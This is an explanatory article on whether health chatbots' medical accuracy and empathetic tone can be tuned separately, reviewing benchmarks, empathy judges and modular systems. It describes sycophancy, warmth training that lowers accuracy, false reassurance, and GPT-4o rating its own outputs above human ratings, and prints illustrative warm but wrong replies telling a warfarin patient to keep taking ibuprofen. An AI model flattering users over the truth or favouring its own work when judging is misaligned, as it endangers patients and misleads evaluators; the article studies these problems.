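# Separating Medical Content from Tone in Health Chatbots: Can Accuracy and Empathy Be Tuned Independently?

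## Medical content, tone and what it means to tune them separately

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Most recent ones run on large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Every reply has medical content and a tone, and some developers work on the two separately, with one prompt or training run for medical accuracy and another for sounding kind. This is safe only if changing the tone leaves the medical content unchanged. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that developers who treat a model's personality as a separate goal assume this, mostly without saying so.

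Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. My knee has been awful, so I've had ibuprofen for two days, and my sister just told me that's dangerous. I'm really scared. What should I do?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Here are four possible replies.

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | "Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Take no more ibuprofen. Call a doctor or pharmacist today. If you pass black stools, vomit blood or hit your head, go to an emergency department at once." | "I'm sorry, that's a frightening thing to hear when you only wanted to ease your knee. Ibuprofen with warfarin does raise the risk of serious bleeding, so please take no more of it and call a doctor or pharmacist today. If you pass black stools, vomit blood or hit your head, go to an emergency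 department at once." |
| **Wrong** | "Ibuprofen does not affect warfarin. Continue both. There is no need to call anyone." | "Oh, I'm so sorry you've had such a scare, and with a sore knee too! Ibuprofen doesn't affect warfarin, so carry on with both and be gentle with yourself today. There's no need to call anyone." |

Tone varies across each row, and medical content varies down each column. The warm but wrong reply is the most worrying, because a frightened reader might well prefer it to the cold but accurate one, and it would leave them taking both drugs.

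### Content and delivery

The content of a reply is its medical claims and advice, including the likelihood and urgency it conveys. The delivery is how the reply presents that content: its tone, wording, order and length, and whether it acknowledges the patient's feelings.

Researchers can separate medical content from tone in practice. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as editors of doctors' messages. To check that the editing had not changed the medical content, the researchers told a model to extract the medical facts and ignore the rest. From "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2", it should extract only the PSA value (PSA is a blood marker that doctors use to watch for prostate cancer). The paper also gives an example that fills three of the four cells above. A man asks when he can cycle again after prostate surgery,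 and his doctor answers correctly but tersely. A chatbot writing from scratch is kinder but gets medical details wrong, while an edited version of the doctor's message keeps the advice and adds the kindness.

Delivery alone can greatly change how a text feels. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), participants found one of two health summaries far more empathetic than the other. In their comments, they attributed this mainly to tone, narrative voice and word choice, not to clinical content.

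Medical content and tone sometimes overlap. Replacing "today" with "when you get a chance" makes the wording softer and changes the advice. "You can relax" is comforting, but to someone at risk of bleeding it is also a medical claim. Order matters too, because a reply could keep every fact and still fail the patient by putting the emergency signs after six sentences of sympathy.

### Empathy, warmth and sycophancy

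Clinical empathy is a professional skill, and its definitions ask for more than a kind tone. Hojat, DeSantis and colleagues (2018), in *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, define it as a mainly cognitive quality: understanding the patient's pain and suffering, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. They separate it from sympathy, which they treat as mainly an emotional reaction. Others give feeling a bigger part. Bennett-Weston and Howick (2025), in *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*, cite a review of 39 definitions that found six common components:

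- exploring the patient's perspective
- understanding it
- reaching a shared understanding with the patient
- feeling something in response
- taking therapeutic action
- maintaining boundaries

Bennett-Weston and Howick also interviewed eight patients and eight practitioners, who agreed that the clinician has to show all this to the patient. "It's about acting like they care," one patient said. That standard is easier for chatbots to meet than one that requires real feeling, but a text-only chatbot can't give many of the signs the interviewees mentioned, such as nodding, eye contact or holding a hand. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* describes the part that can be done in writing, which is to understand the patient's emotional state, express that understanding to the patient, and act on it.

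Two of the six components involve medical content. Exploring the patient's perspective means asking questions whose answers may change the right advice, and therapeutic action is often the advice itself. On a strict reading, then, the warm but wrong reply about warfarin fails as clinical empathy because it does not help.

Most chatbot research measures something narrower, perceived empathy, which is how far a reader or judge finds that a text understands and cares about the patient, whatever produced that impression. Ratings depend heavily on who is judging. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients gave their oncologists' empathy an average of 85 out of 100, while the oncologists gave themselves 62, and the two sets of ratings were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Only the patients'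 ratings were associated with lower anxiety and higher satisfaction afterwards. The length of a reply may also affect perceived empathy. In *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), thirty people rated replies to nine scenarios and gave chatbots 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, against 2.6 for health professionals, but longer replies tended to score higher, which may explain part of the chatbots' lead. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of studies that compared the two on empathy, found that all but one used an unvalidated or home-made measure, often a single question.

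Warmth is broader than empathy and easier to produce. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intent, through signals of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. An exclamation mark and the phrase "we'll sort this out together" add warmth without any understanding of the patient's situation.

Sycophancy is putting agreement with users or flattery ahead of the truth. It is a failure of content, though the tone is often warm. The warm, wrong reply in the table is not clearly sycophantic, since the patient never claimed that the combination was safe. If the message had ended "but they sell it without a prescription, so it must be fine", the same reply would have been clearly sycophantic. A cold reply to that message, such as "Correct. Continue both", would also be sycophantic.

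### Why health services want both

Health chatbots clearly need to be accurate. The case for empathy rests partly on decency and partly on modest evidence that it helps patients. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) pooled randomised trials, seven of which tested empathic consultations. Patients who had these consultations did slightly better on pain, anxiety and satisfaction, by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). If pain scores have a standard deviation of about two points on a ten-point scale, that is roughly a third of a point.

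The same review found a larger benefit, 0.43 standard deviations on psychological outcomes (mostly pain), in trials where practitioners encouraged patients to expect improvement. This complicates separating content from tone, since "this will probably help you" is both a claim about the treatment and a kind thing to say.

The main weaknesses Howick and colleagues name are that trials of this kind are difficult to blind and that results for some comparisons varied a good deal between trials. The seven empathy trials also covered quite different problems, and *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* lists chronic pain, irritable bowel syndrome and distress in cancer patients among them. Endicott College's *Strong doctor-patient relationships improve health outcomes* (2026) reports on a newer, larger pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 18,046 patients, in which communication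 training for clinicians improved physical health, again by a small amount.

*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) randomised 53 general practices in England and Wales, with 1,682 patients, to a short online course in empathy and realistic optimism or to usual care. Clinicians given access to the course became more confident communicators and stayed so for months, but their patients' pain and sense of being able to manage did not differ from the control group's. Perhaps less than an hour of e-learning changes how clinicians feel about their consultations more than it changes the consultations. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care* (Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of such training and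 found more consistent gains in what professionals reported about themselves than in what patients and families reported.

The trials also all studied human clinicians. Bishop and colleagues excluded patients who consulted only in writing, the situation closest to using a chatbot. So the trials give health services a reason to care about empathy, but they don't establish that a warmer chatbot makes anyone healthier.

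### How developers set a model's tone

The least invasive tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message ("You are a caring assistant. Acknowledge the patient's feelings before giving advice"). The instructions don't change the model itself, so the old tone returns if the developer deletes them.

In fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples, such as a few thousand conversations with warmly worded replies. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies more probable. The model then uses the new tone without being instructed to. But its tone and medical knowledge both depend on these weights, and ordinary fine-tuning does not limit the changes to tone.

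In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, so nobody has to write example answers. The scorer may be a group of people or another model that imitates their preferences. The danger is that training reinforces whatever raises the score. If raters reward replies that make patients feel better, a comforting but false reply can score as high as a true one that is well phrased.

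### What "independent" could mean

People who argue over whether accuracy and empathy are independent may mean different things by "independent". One claim is that each can be defined without mentioning the other. The table of replies makes this plausible, though reassurance and urgency are borderline cases. A second claim is that a judge can score one quality without being influenced by the other. This is harder than it looks, since a reader who likes a reply may rate it higher on everything.

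Developers need to be able to change a chatbot's medical content without changing its tone, or its tone without changing its medical content. Being able to define and measure the two separately doesn't guarantee this. Height and weight, for example, are defined and measured separately, but a child can't grow much taller without getting heavier.

A chatbot can be given a tone setting *t* (neutral or warm, for example) and a medical setting *c* (an older or a newer clinical reference for it to consult). Its accuracy *A*(*t*, *c*) and perceived empathy *E*(*t*, *c*) could in principle depend on both settings. The two qualities can be tuned separately if *A* depends only on *c* and *E* depends only on *t*. A simple test is to change the tone setting, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the accuracy score changes, then to change only the medical setting and check whether the empathy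 score changes.

Suppose that switching from a neutral to a warm tone raises empathy from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5 while accuracy stays at 88%. The developer then adds the newer reference. Accuracy rises to 94%, but empathy falls to 3.4 because the better-informed replies contain more warnings. This chatbot passes the test for separate tuning when the tone changes, but not when the medical content does.

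A test of whether tone can be tuned separately must show that empathy changed, because a tone setting that does nothing will also leave accuracy unchanged. It also needs a margin for how much accuracy can shift and still count as unchanged. With 500 questions and a true accuracy near 90%, chance alone can move a measured score by two or three points either way, so a real loss of one point would be indistinguishable from chance. Finally, the test has to change the setting within one model rather than compare different chatbots. If newer models happen to be both more accurate and kinder, the two scores will rise together across models, whatever happens to accuracy when a developer makes one model warmer.

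### Trade-offs and curves

A chatbot shows a trade-off when it fails the test because one quality improves only as the other gets worse. Plotting the two scores against each other at each tone setting gives a trade-off curve. The numbers below are invented and compare two methods. Method A gives the model increasingly strong instructions to be warm while it writes its answer. Method B has the model answer first and then reword the answer.

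| Tone setting | Method A: accuracy | Method A: empathy (of 5) | Method B: accuracy | Method B: empathy (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 90% | 2.0 | 90% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 89% | 3.0 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 85% | 3.8 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 3 (warmest) | 78% | 4.3 | 88% | 4.2 |

Under method A, the first step raises empathy by one point and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while the last step raises empathy by only half a point and lowers accuracy by seven percentage points. A developer who compared only the two ends would report a loss of 12 percentage points and miss that most of the empathy gain came with little loss of accuracy. Under method B, accuracy does not fall in the first two steps and drops slightly at the end.

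Finding that one method of adding empathy reduces a chatbot's accuracy doesn't show that every method will. Even after many such results, the next method might do better, whereas a single method that adds empathy without reducing accuracy proves that it can be done, at least over the range tested. Ibrahim and colleagues found trade-offs when they fine-tuned models for warmth, and smaller, less consistent ones when they asked for the same warmth in a system prompt. They do not claim that every way of adding warmth has the same effect.

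To show that the trade-off is unavoidable, one would need an argument about accuracy and empathy themselves. Perhaps some patients will hear certain true statements as uncaring however gently anyone phrases them. If so, no method would remove the trade-off for those statements.

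## How accuracy and empathy are scored separately

To test whether accuracy and empathy can be tuned separately, researchers need a score for each that isn't affected by the other. They have several good ways to score accuracy, but their methods for scoring empathy are newer and agree with each other less.

### Exam questions

The simplest accuracy measure is a multiple-choice exam. MedQA, the best-known one for language models, uses questions from medical licensing exams and scores a model by the share it answers correctly. Tone can't affect the score, because a program only compares the letter the model picked with the correct one. But the exam misses most of what can go wrong when a model writes to a patient. For example, a chatbot that picks "stop the ibuprofen" out of four options may still understate the urgency in a kindly worded message.

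The best models also have no room left to improve on MedQA. Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) that a model called Darwin scored 100% on the exam in September 2026. MedQA can't show further gains in such a model, and it may miss small losses, since the model could get somewhat worse before it answered anything wrongly. The exam is more informative for the small open models that researchers often use in experiments on tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Before any further training, these models answered between 59% and 68% of 500 MedQA questions correctly.

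Real patients' questions rarely resemble exam questions. Luo and colleagues used a model to classify the 163 patient messages in their study of empathetic editing, all from men who had undergone prostate surgery. The model classified 149 (91%) as needing information from the patient's own records, such as test results or treatment history.

### Rubrics written by doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, scores free-text replies instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, with about 48,000 marking criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, so the criteria can be specific. For the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin, a rubric might give points for advising the patient to stop the ibuprofen and for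 listing the signs of bleeding, and deduct them for calling the combination safe. A language model, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria each reply meets. Researchers call a model in this role a model judge.

Ko, Tsai and Peng (2026), in *DeCode*, describe how HealthBench is organised. Each conversation has one of seven themes, among them emergencies, tasks that involve health data, messages that leave out something the model should ask about, and questions it has to answer under uncertainty. The criteria fall under five axes:

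- accuracy
- completeness
- communication quality
- context awareness
- instruction following

Empathy is not one of HealthBench's axes. Communication quality comes closest, but a reply can be clear and well organised without acknowledging that the patient is scared. The overall score measures delivery even less well. Ko and colleagues tested several models on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's most difficult subset. With no special prompting, GPT-5.2 scored 36.6% overall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.4%, but their communication quality scores were nearly equal, at 68.0% and 67.3%. Finding out how a change of tone affected a chatbot therefore requires looking at each axis.

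A model can judge replies about as well as another doctor would, so using one as the judge is less of a weakness than it may sound. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper about building clinical language models, tried Gemma-4-31B as the judge in place of GPT-4.1. The test set had 29,511 judgements about whether a reply met a criterion, each labelled by two to five doctors. Gemma's agreement with the doctors was 0.698, and the doctors' agreement with one another was 0.672. The measure is macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Doctors themselves often disagree, though, about whether a reply meets a criterion.

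Switching judges in the middle of an experiment would be a serious mistake, because the gap between two judges' scores can change direction, and no single correction could fix that. In the same paper, Gemma graded replies by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published scores on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, and 6.4 points lower on a version limited to criteria that several doctors had agreed on.

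Using the same judge for the neutral and warm replies mostly removes this problem, but that judge may still be more lenient towards a mistake when the wording is kind. Agreement with doctors doesn't rule this out, because doctors may be more lenient too.

### HealthBench scores in late 2026

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. When the benchmark came out in spring 2026, replies written by doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff.

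By September the best models had passed 60. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, so gaps of two or three points between companies' models don't mean much. The table shows that models still have plenty of room to improve on this benchmark, unlike on MedQA.

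LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the best of three models on HealthBench Hard in June 2026, with a score of 33.1 after adjustment for length and 31.1 before. The unadjusted score is lower than the 36.6 that Ko and colleagues reported for the older GPT-5.2. Differences in the judge, the settings or the length of the replies seem a likelier explanation than the newer model being worse at medicine, and they are a good reason not to compare scores from different sources.

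A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so adjusting scores for length makes sense when the aim is to rank models. In an experiment on tone, however, adding two sentences of sympathy could lower a reply's adjusted score even though every medical claim is the same. An experimenter would do better to report the unadjusted score as well, or to compare replies of equal length.

OpenAI's health evaluations still don't give empathy its own score alongside accuracy. They assess accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. The company's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, covers HealthBench and MentalHealthBench in separate sections. Shi and colleagues criticise benchmarks in general for testing factual accuracy on one set of questions and emotional support on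 another, when real users often need both in the same reply.

### Checking facts against an original reply

When a model rewrites a doctor's answer, a researcher can ask the narrower question of whether the medical content changed. Luo and colleagues answer it by comparing the two texts fact by fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, splits the original reply *d* into a list of medical facts *C* and the rewritten reply *d′* into a list *C′*. It then checks each fact against the other text. In the formulas below, [*d′* ⊨ *c*] equals 1 if the rewritten reply fully supports the fact *c*, and 0 otherwise.

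Fact recall = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ [*d′* ⊨ *c*], summed over every fact *c* in the original

Fact precision = (1 / |*C′*|) × Σ [*d* ⊨ *c′*], summed over every fact *c′* in the rewritten reply

Fact recall is the share of the original reply's facts that the rewritten reply keeps, and fact precision is the share of the rewritten reply's facts that the original supports. Suppose a doctor writes a slightly shorter version of the accurate warfarin reply, and a model then rewrites it to be more empathetic.

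| Medical fact | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Yes | Yes |
| Take no more ibuprofen | Yes | Yes |
| Go to an emergency department if you pass black stools | Yes | Yes |
| Go to an emergency department if you vomit blood | Yes | Yes |
| Call a doctor or pharmacist today | Yes | No |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer painkiller with warfarin | No | Yes |
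| Two days of ibuprofen is too little to cause bleeding | No | Yes |

The rewritten reply keeps four of the original's five facts, so fact recall is 4/5, or 0.80. It contains six facts, four of which the original supports, so fact precision is 4/6, or 0.67.

The two additions lower precision by the same amount, though the one about paracetamol is true and useful and the other is false and dangerous. Precision measures faithfulness to the doctor's message, so adding a true fact that the doctor left out lowers it. If the doctor had made a mistake, a rewrite would lose marks for correcting it but not for repeating it. So a low score for a chatbot that answers without seeing the doctor's reply doesn't show that its answer is wrong, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Every fact also has equal weight, so losing the advice to call someone today lowers the score no more than losing any other fact,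 even though it may be the most important line in the message.

The averaging method can also affect the score. Luo and colleagues report one figure that pools the facts from all replies and another that scores each reply and then takes the mean. If a model keeps one of two facts in a short reply and nine of ten in a long one, pooled recall is 10/12, or 0.83, while the mean per reply is 0.70. The mean per reply better reflects what the typical patient receives.

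Two machine-learning researchers checked the facts Gemini had flagged as lost or added in replies edited by another model, Llama 3.1. They confirmed 139 of 191 flagged losses (72.7%) and 219 of 262 flagged additions (83.6%). Many of the false alarms were paraphrases that kept the meaning. Removing the false alarms would raise recall for these edits from 0.80 to about 0.85, and precision from 0.79 to about 0.82. The researchers checked only the changes Gemini had flagged, so their figures don't measure how many it missed.

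Two urologists read all 163 edited replies without seeing Gemini's results and found possible fabrications or clinical errors in 32. The most common type, with 13 cases, was a follow-up recommendation that the doctor had not made. In 29 of the 32 replies (90.6%), Gemini had flagged at least one fact for the same type of error.

It caught only one of two cases of false reassurance. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the miss may have occurred because the instructions for extracting facts exclude emotional support, and a false "there's nothing to worry about" can be mistaken for it. A model tuned to sound kind could easily give false reassurance, so it would be worth having a clinician check for it separately.

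Gemini was also one of the four models that edited the doctors' messages, and it scored its own edits as the most faithful. A second checker from another company would make that ranking more convincing.

### Human ratings of empathy

There is no answer key for empathy. Questionnaires such as the Jefferson Scale measure empathy in human clinicians, but Luo and colleagues warn against applying them directly to a language model's text. Most researchers therefore ask people to rate the empathy of a reply.

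In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) score empathy on two scales from 1 to 3, one for affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and one for cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's point of view). On the affective scale, a reply gets 1 if it shows little or no emotional resonance, 2 if it acknowledges the patient's feelings but only partly shares or validates them, and 3 if it fully does so. They chose three levels because it is hard to distinguish objectively between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale. However, scores bunch together on a short scale. When language models did the rating, cognitive empathy averaged between 2.8 and 3.0 for almost every group of patients, which leaves hardly any room to detect an improvement.

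Shi and colleagues had people rate replies from 1 to 5 and found that raters applied quite different standards to the same text. But the raters tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic, which is a good reason to compare replies in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

### Model judges of empathy

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers often use a model judge to score empathy too. Luo and colleagues built one that compares two replies to a patient's message and either picks the more empathetic reply or rates them equal. An earlier version had no option for a tie, so it had to pick a winner even when the replies were equally empathetic.

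Luo and colleagues validated the new judge against three men who had had prostate surgery and who compared doctors' replies with a chatbot's. The judge's agreement with the men was 0.57 when it ran on Qwen3 and 0.55 on Llama 3. Earlier work reported 0.23 for the version without ties. The improvement looks large, but three patients is a very small group and the 0.23 came from a different study. The judge's instructions also don't define empathy, which they list as a limitation.

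The judge is most reliable when the difference in empathy is obvious. With either Qwen3 or Llama 3 as the judge model, it rated the edited replies more empathetic than the doctors' originals in over 90% of pairs. It was much less stable when a model had written both replies. In one comparison, the model Mistral had edited doctors' messages and also answered the same patients from scratch. The edited replies won 54% of the pairs and lost 7% when Qwen3 was the judge, but won 25% and lost 75% when Llama 3 was. A developer choosing between the two methods would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

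A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a difference. A reply that is slightly kinder than the doctor's and one that is far kinder could both win every time.

Yao and colleagues found ratings to be similarly unstable. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis, covering 156 combinations of patient and illness, and then had each model rate both sets. The two models' ratings correlated at below 0.5, and GPT-4o's ratings for affective empathy were about 0.3 points higher than Claude's on the three-point scale. GPT-4o also rated its own speeches significantly higher than human raters did, for both kinds of empathy and in all four patient groups that the humans assessed. Claude's ratings of the same speeches did not differ significantly from the human ratings, but the only human raters were four members of the research team, so the comparison could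 have missed a modest bias. The GPT-4o result is still a good reason not to have a model rate its own tone.

Both models' scores were also further from the human average on speeches that the human raters disagreed on. Adding more model judges may not help much with those speeches.

### SocioT Warmth

SocioT Warmth is a cheaper, automatic score. It is a log-ratio that roughly compares the probability a language model assigns to a text when the supposed speaker is warm and close with the probability it assigns when the speaker is cold and distant. A positive score means the text fits the warm speaker better. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to check that their training had made models warmer.

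The score needs no raters or judging instructions and gives the same result every time. But a reply can sound like a friend without showing an understanding of the patient, and Shi and colleagues tested how well the score tracks empathy as readers perceive it. For each question, they had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic reply with similar content, and had a smaller model write a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply, and the one with the higher median rating in a pair counted as more empathetic. The researchers then measured how often each automatic evaluator picked the same reply. Some questions were about everyday life and had no single right answer, while others had an answer that could be checked.

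| Evaluator | Everyday questions | Checkable questions | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Shi and colleagues' best trained evaluator | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| SocioT Warmth | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

If people had a clear preference in every pair, guessing would score about 0.5. SocioT Warmth scored lower, so on this test it more often gave the higher score to the reply that people found less empathetic. Shi and colleagues also scored models they had trained, and after one training run on the model Qwen3-8B, SocioT Warmth rose while five of the six other evaluators gave lower scores for empathy. A rise in SocioT Warmth is reasonable evidence that a model's language has become more intimate, but poor evidence that patients would feel better understood.

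Gemini does much better at 0.80, but its judgments still differ from people's on one pair in five. Shi and colleagues add that Gemini and GPT-4o are less reliable when the difference in empathy is subtle. This is a problem for developers who add warmth a little at a time, because most of the differences they produce will be subtle.

### Designs that isolate the effect of tone

Even with perfect scoring, an experiment can mislead if something besides tone changes. Researchers can prevent this in several ways, each addressing a different alternative explanation.

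One way to score accuracy and empathy separately is to write matched pairs of replies that have the same medical content and differ only in tone. For their checkable questions, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer and had it write an empathetic and an unempathetic reply around it, at similar length. If readers find the intended empathetic reply more empathetic, neither its correctness nor its length can be the reason. Matched pairs are therefore a good way to test an empathy score. They can't show whether a chatbot would keep its content intact when it writes warm replies unaided, because the experimenter has held the content fixed.

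Another approach is to request increasing levels of empathy. Luo and colleagues asked their editing model for replies that were "empathic", then "high empathic", then "extreme empathic", and found that fact precision fell with each level while fact recall held steady. Shi and colleagues wrote four system prompts that ranged from avoiding emotional language to putting emotional connection first. A loss that grows with each level is unlikely to result from the wording of a single prompt, and testing several levels helps locate where the loss begins. However, the prompts set only how much empathy is requested, so drawing a trade-off curve also requires scoring the empathy in the replies.

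Prompts differ in detail as well as warmth. A detailed prompt for warmth raised Llama's score on a set of school maths problems from 0.39 to 0.65. Shi and colleagues suggest this was probably because detailed instructions of any kind helped the model reason. Comparing the prompt with an equally detailed but neutral one would test this explanation.

Fine-tuning a model on new conversations can make it worse at other tasks, whatever the tone of those conversations. Shi and colleagues controlled for this by training two copies of each model on the same 15,870 conversations between users and ChatGPT, one with the original replies and one with those replies rewritten to be warm. The effect of warmth is the difference between the two copies. Comparing the warm copy with the untrained model can be badly misleading. One model's MedQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.59 after the warm training, but it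 fell to 0.58 after training on the original replies.

This control does not rule out damage from the rewriting itself, because the warm replies were rewritten and the originals were not. Ibrahim and colleagues included a cold-tone control, which uses replies that a model has rewritten to be cold. If the warm copy loses accuracy and the cold copy doesn't, neither rewriting nor a change of style in general can explain the loss. If both lose the same amount, warmth is probably not the cause.

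The last design crosses tone with correctness, as in the table of four warfarin replies, and it tests the judges. An experimenter shows a judge all four versions and asks for an accuracy score. Suppose the scores out of 10 come out like this:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 9 | 9 |
| **Wrong** | 1 | 3 |

The medical content is the same across each row, so the accuracy scores should be too. Here warmth doesn't change the scores of the accurate replies, but it adds two points to the score of the wrong one. An experimenter who had tested the judge only on accurate replies would have concluded that tone didn't affect its scores. With this judge, a chatbot that became warmer and slightly less accurate could appear to be as accurate as before. The same four replies can test an empathy score, which should stay the same down each column. Both tests work equally well when the judge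 is a person.

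## Systems that plan medical content and delivery in separate steps

One way to tune medical content and delivery separately is to plan them in separate steps. One component decides what the reply must contain, another decides how to say it, and a language model writes the text. Content and delivery then have their own settings, but these may still interfere with each other because both shape the same sentences.

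### MEDCOD

*MEDCOD* (Compton, Valmianski and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, which takes a patient's history by asking about symptoms. An expert system picks what to ask about next, using a database, maintained by medical experts, of 830 diseases and 2,052 findings (symptoms, signs and facts about the patient). A small classifier then uses the last question, the patient's answer and the next finding to pick one of four emotional codes: affirmative, empathy, apology or none. Finally, the language model DialoGPT turns the finding and the code into a question. Given "generalized weakness" and the empathy code, it wrote "Sorry to know that. Are you weak all over?"

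Five medical professionals used 1-to-5 scales to rate the questions that three versions of the system asked at 100 points in real conversations.

| Version | Medical accuracy | Fluency | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wording per finding | 4.96 | 4.94 | 2.77 |
| Varied wording, no emotion | 4.88 | 4.83 | 2.81 |
| Varied wording and emotion | 4.87 | 4.73 | 3.89 |

Adding emotion raised empathy by more than a point and lowered medical accuracy by only 0.01. Varying the wording caused most of the small loss in accuracy. Paraphrasing can change a question's meaning, and medical professionals accepted only 78% of the paraphrases GPT-3 wrote for the training data. For example, "Are you sleepy?" refers to the present moment, but the finding was sleepiness that comes and goes through the day.

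The professionals also played the patient in whole conversations with the full system and the fixed-wording version. They preferred the full system in 54.4% of conversations and the fixed wording in 17.8%, and rated the rest equal. When they preferred the fixed wording, it was often because the full system had added something like "Thanks for the input" where saying nothing would have been better. The two versions differed in both variety and emotion, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference was due to emotion.

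History taking is an easy case for separating content from delivery. A question about headaches makes no medical claim and gives no advice, so expressing sympathy before it can't distort either. But the right delivery still depended on the content. The classifier selected an apology mainly based on the next question, since a question about sexual partners calls for an apology and one about headaches does not.

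### How DeCode builds a reply

Ko and colleagues extended the idea to full answers with DeCode, a four-module chain of prompts to an existing language model. It needs no training, so developers can use it with almost any model. The table follows the message from the patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin through the modules. The outputs are invented, but they fit the prompts' instructions.

| Module | Receives | Might pass on |
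|---|---|---|
| Profiler | The conversation | Background: takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat; age, job and living situation not specified. Needs: to know what to do now. |
| Formulator | The conversation | Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so take no more. Call a doctor or pharmacist today. Go to an emergency department for black stools, vomiting blood or a blow to the head. Ask about a safer painkiller. |
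| Strategist | The conversation and everything above | To do: open with the instruction to stop ibuprofen; acknowledge the fright; ask about any bleeding. Not to do: explain how clotting works; promise that all will be well. |
| Synthesizer | The conversation, the Formulator's checklist and the Strategist's two lists | The reply |

The Formulator's prompt limits it to content ("You are NOT deciding tone or style"), and the module never sees the Strategist's plan. As a result, nothing can be dropped from the checklist at this stage to make the reply sound gentler.

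The Strategist has much more freedom. Its instructions are to plan how to answer, not to write the answer, but they also include choosing which checklist items matter most and which types of content to avoid, such as long lists of unlikely diagnoses, or strong reassurance when there may be warning signs. These are partly decisions about medical content, and they can conflict with the Synthesizer's instructions to cover every checklist item, ideally with at least a sentence each. Because the Synthesizer rereads the conversation, it could also add a medical claim that neither planner proposed.

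Ko and colleagues describe the resulting replies as empathetic, but none of the prompts includes an instruction to be empathetic. The Profiler's form has fields for age, occupation, finances and living situation, but not for feelings. The Profiler might record a statement like "I'm really scared" under "other context". Otherwise, the Strategist would have to identify the fear from the conversation.

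### DeCode's effect on accuracy and communication

Ko and colleagues tested DeCode on HealthBench, which uses realistic conversations and doctors' marking criteria. DeCode raised the overall score of OpenAI's o3 on the full benchmark from 57.8% to 67.8%. The table compares each model's scores when answering directly and when used inside DeCode.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, DeCode | Communication quality, direct | Communication quality, DeCode |
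|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, full set | 66.4 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| o3, hard set | 45.6 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.2, hard set | 49.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hard set | 28.6 | 49.5 | 67.3 | 53.5 |
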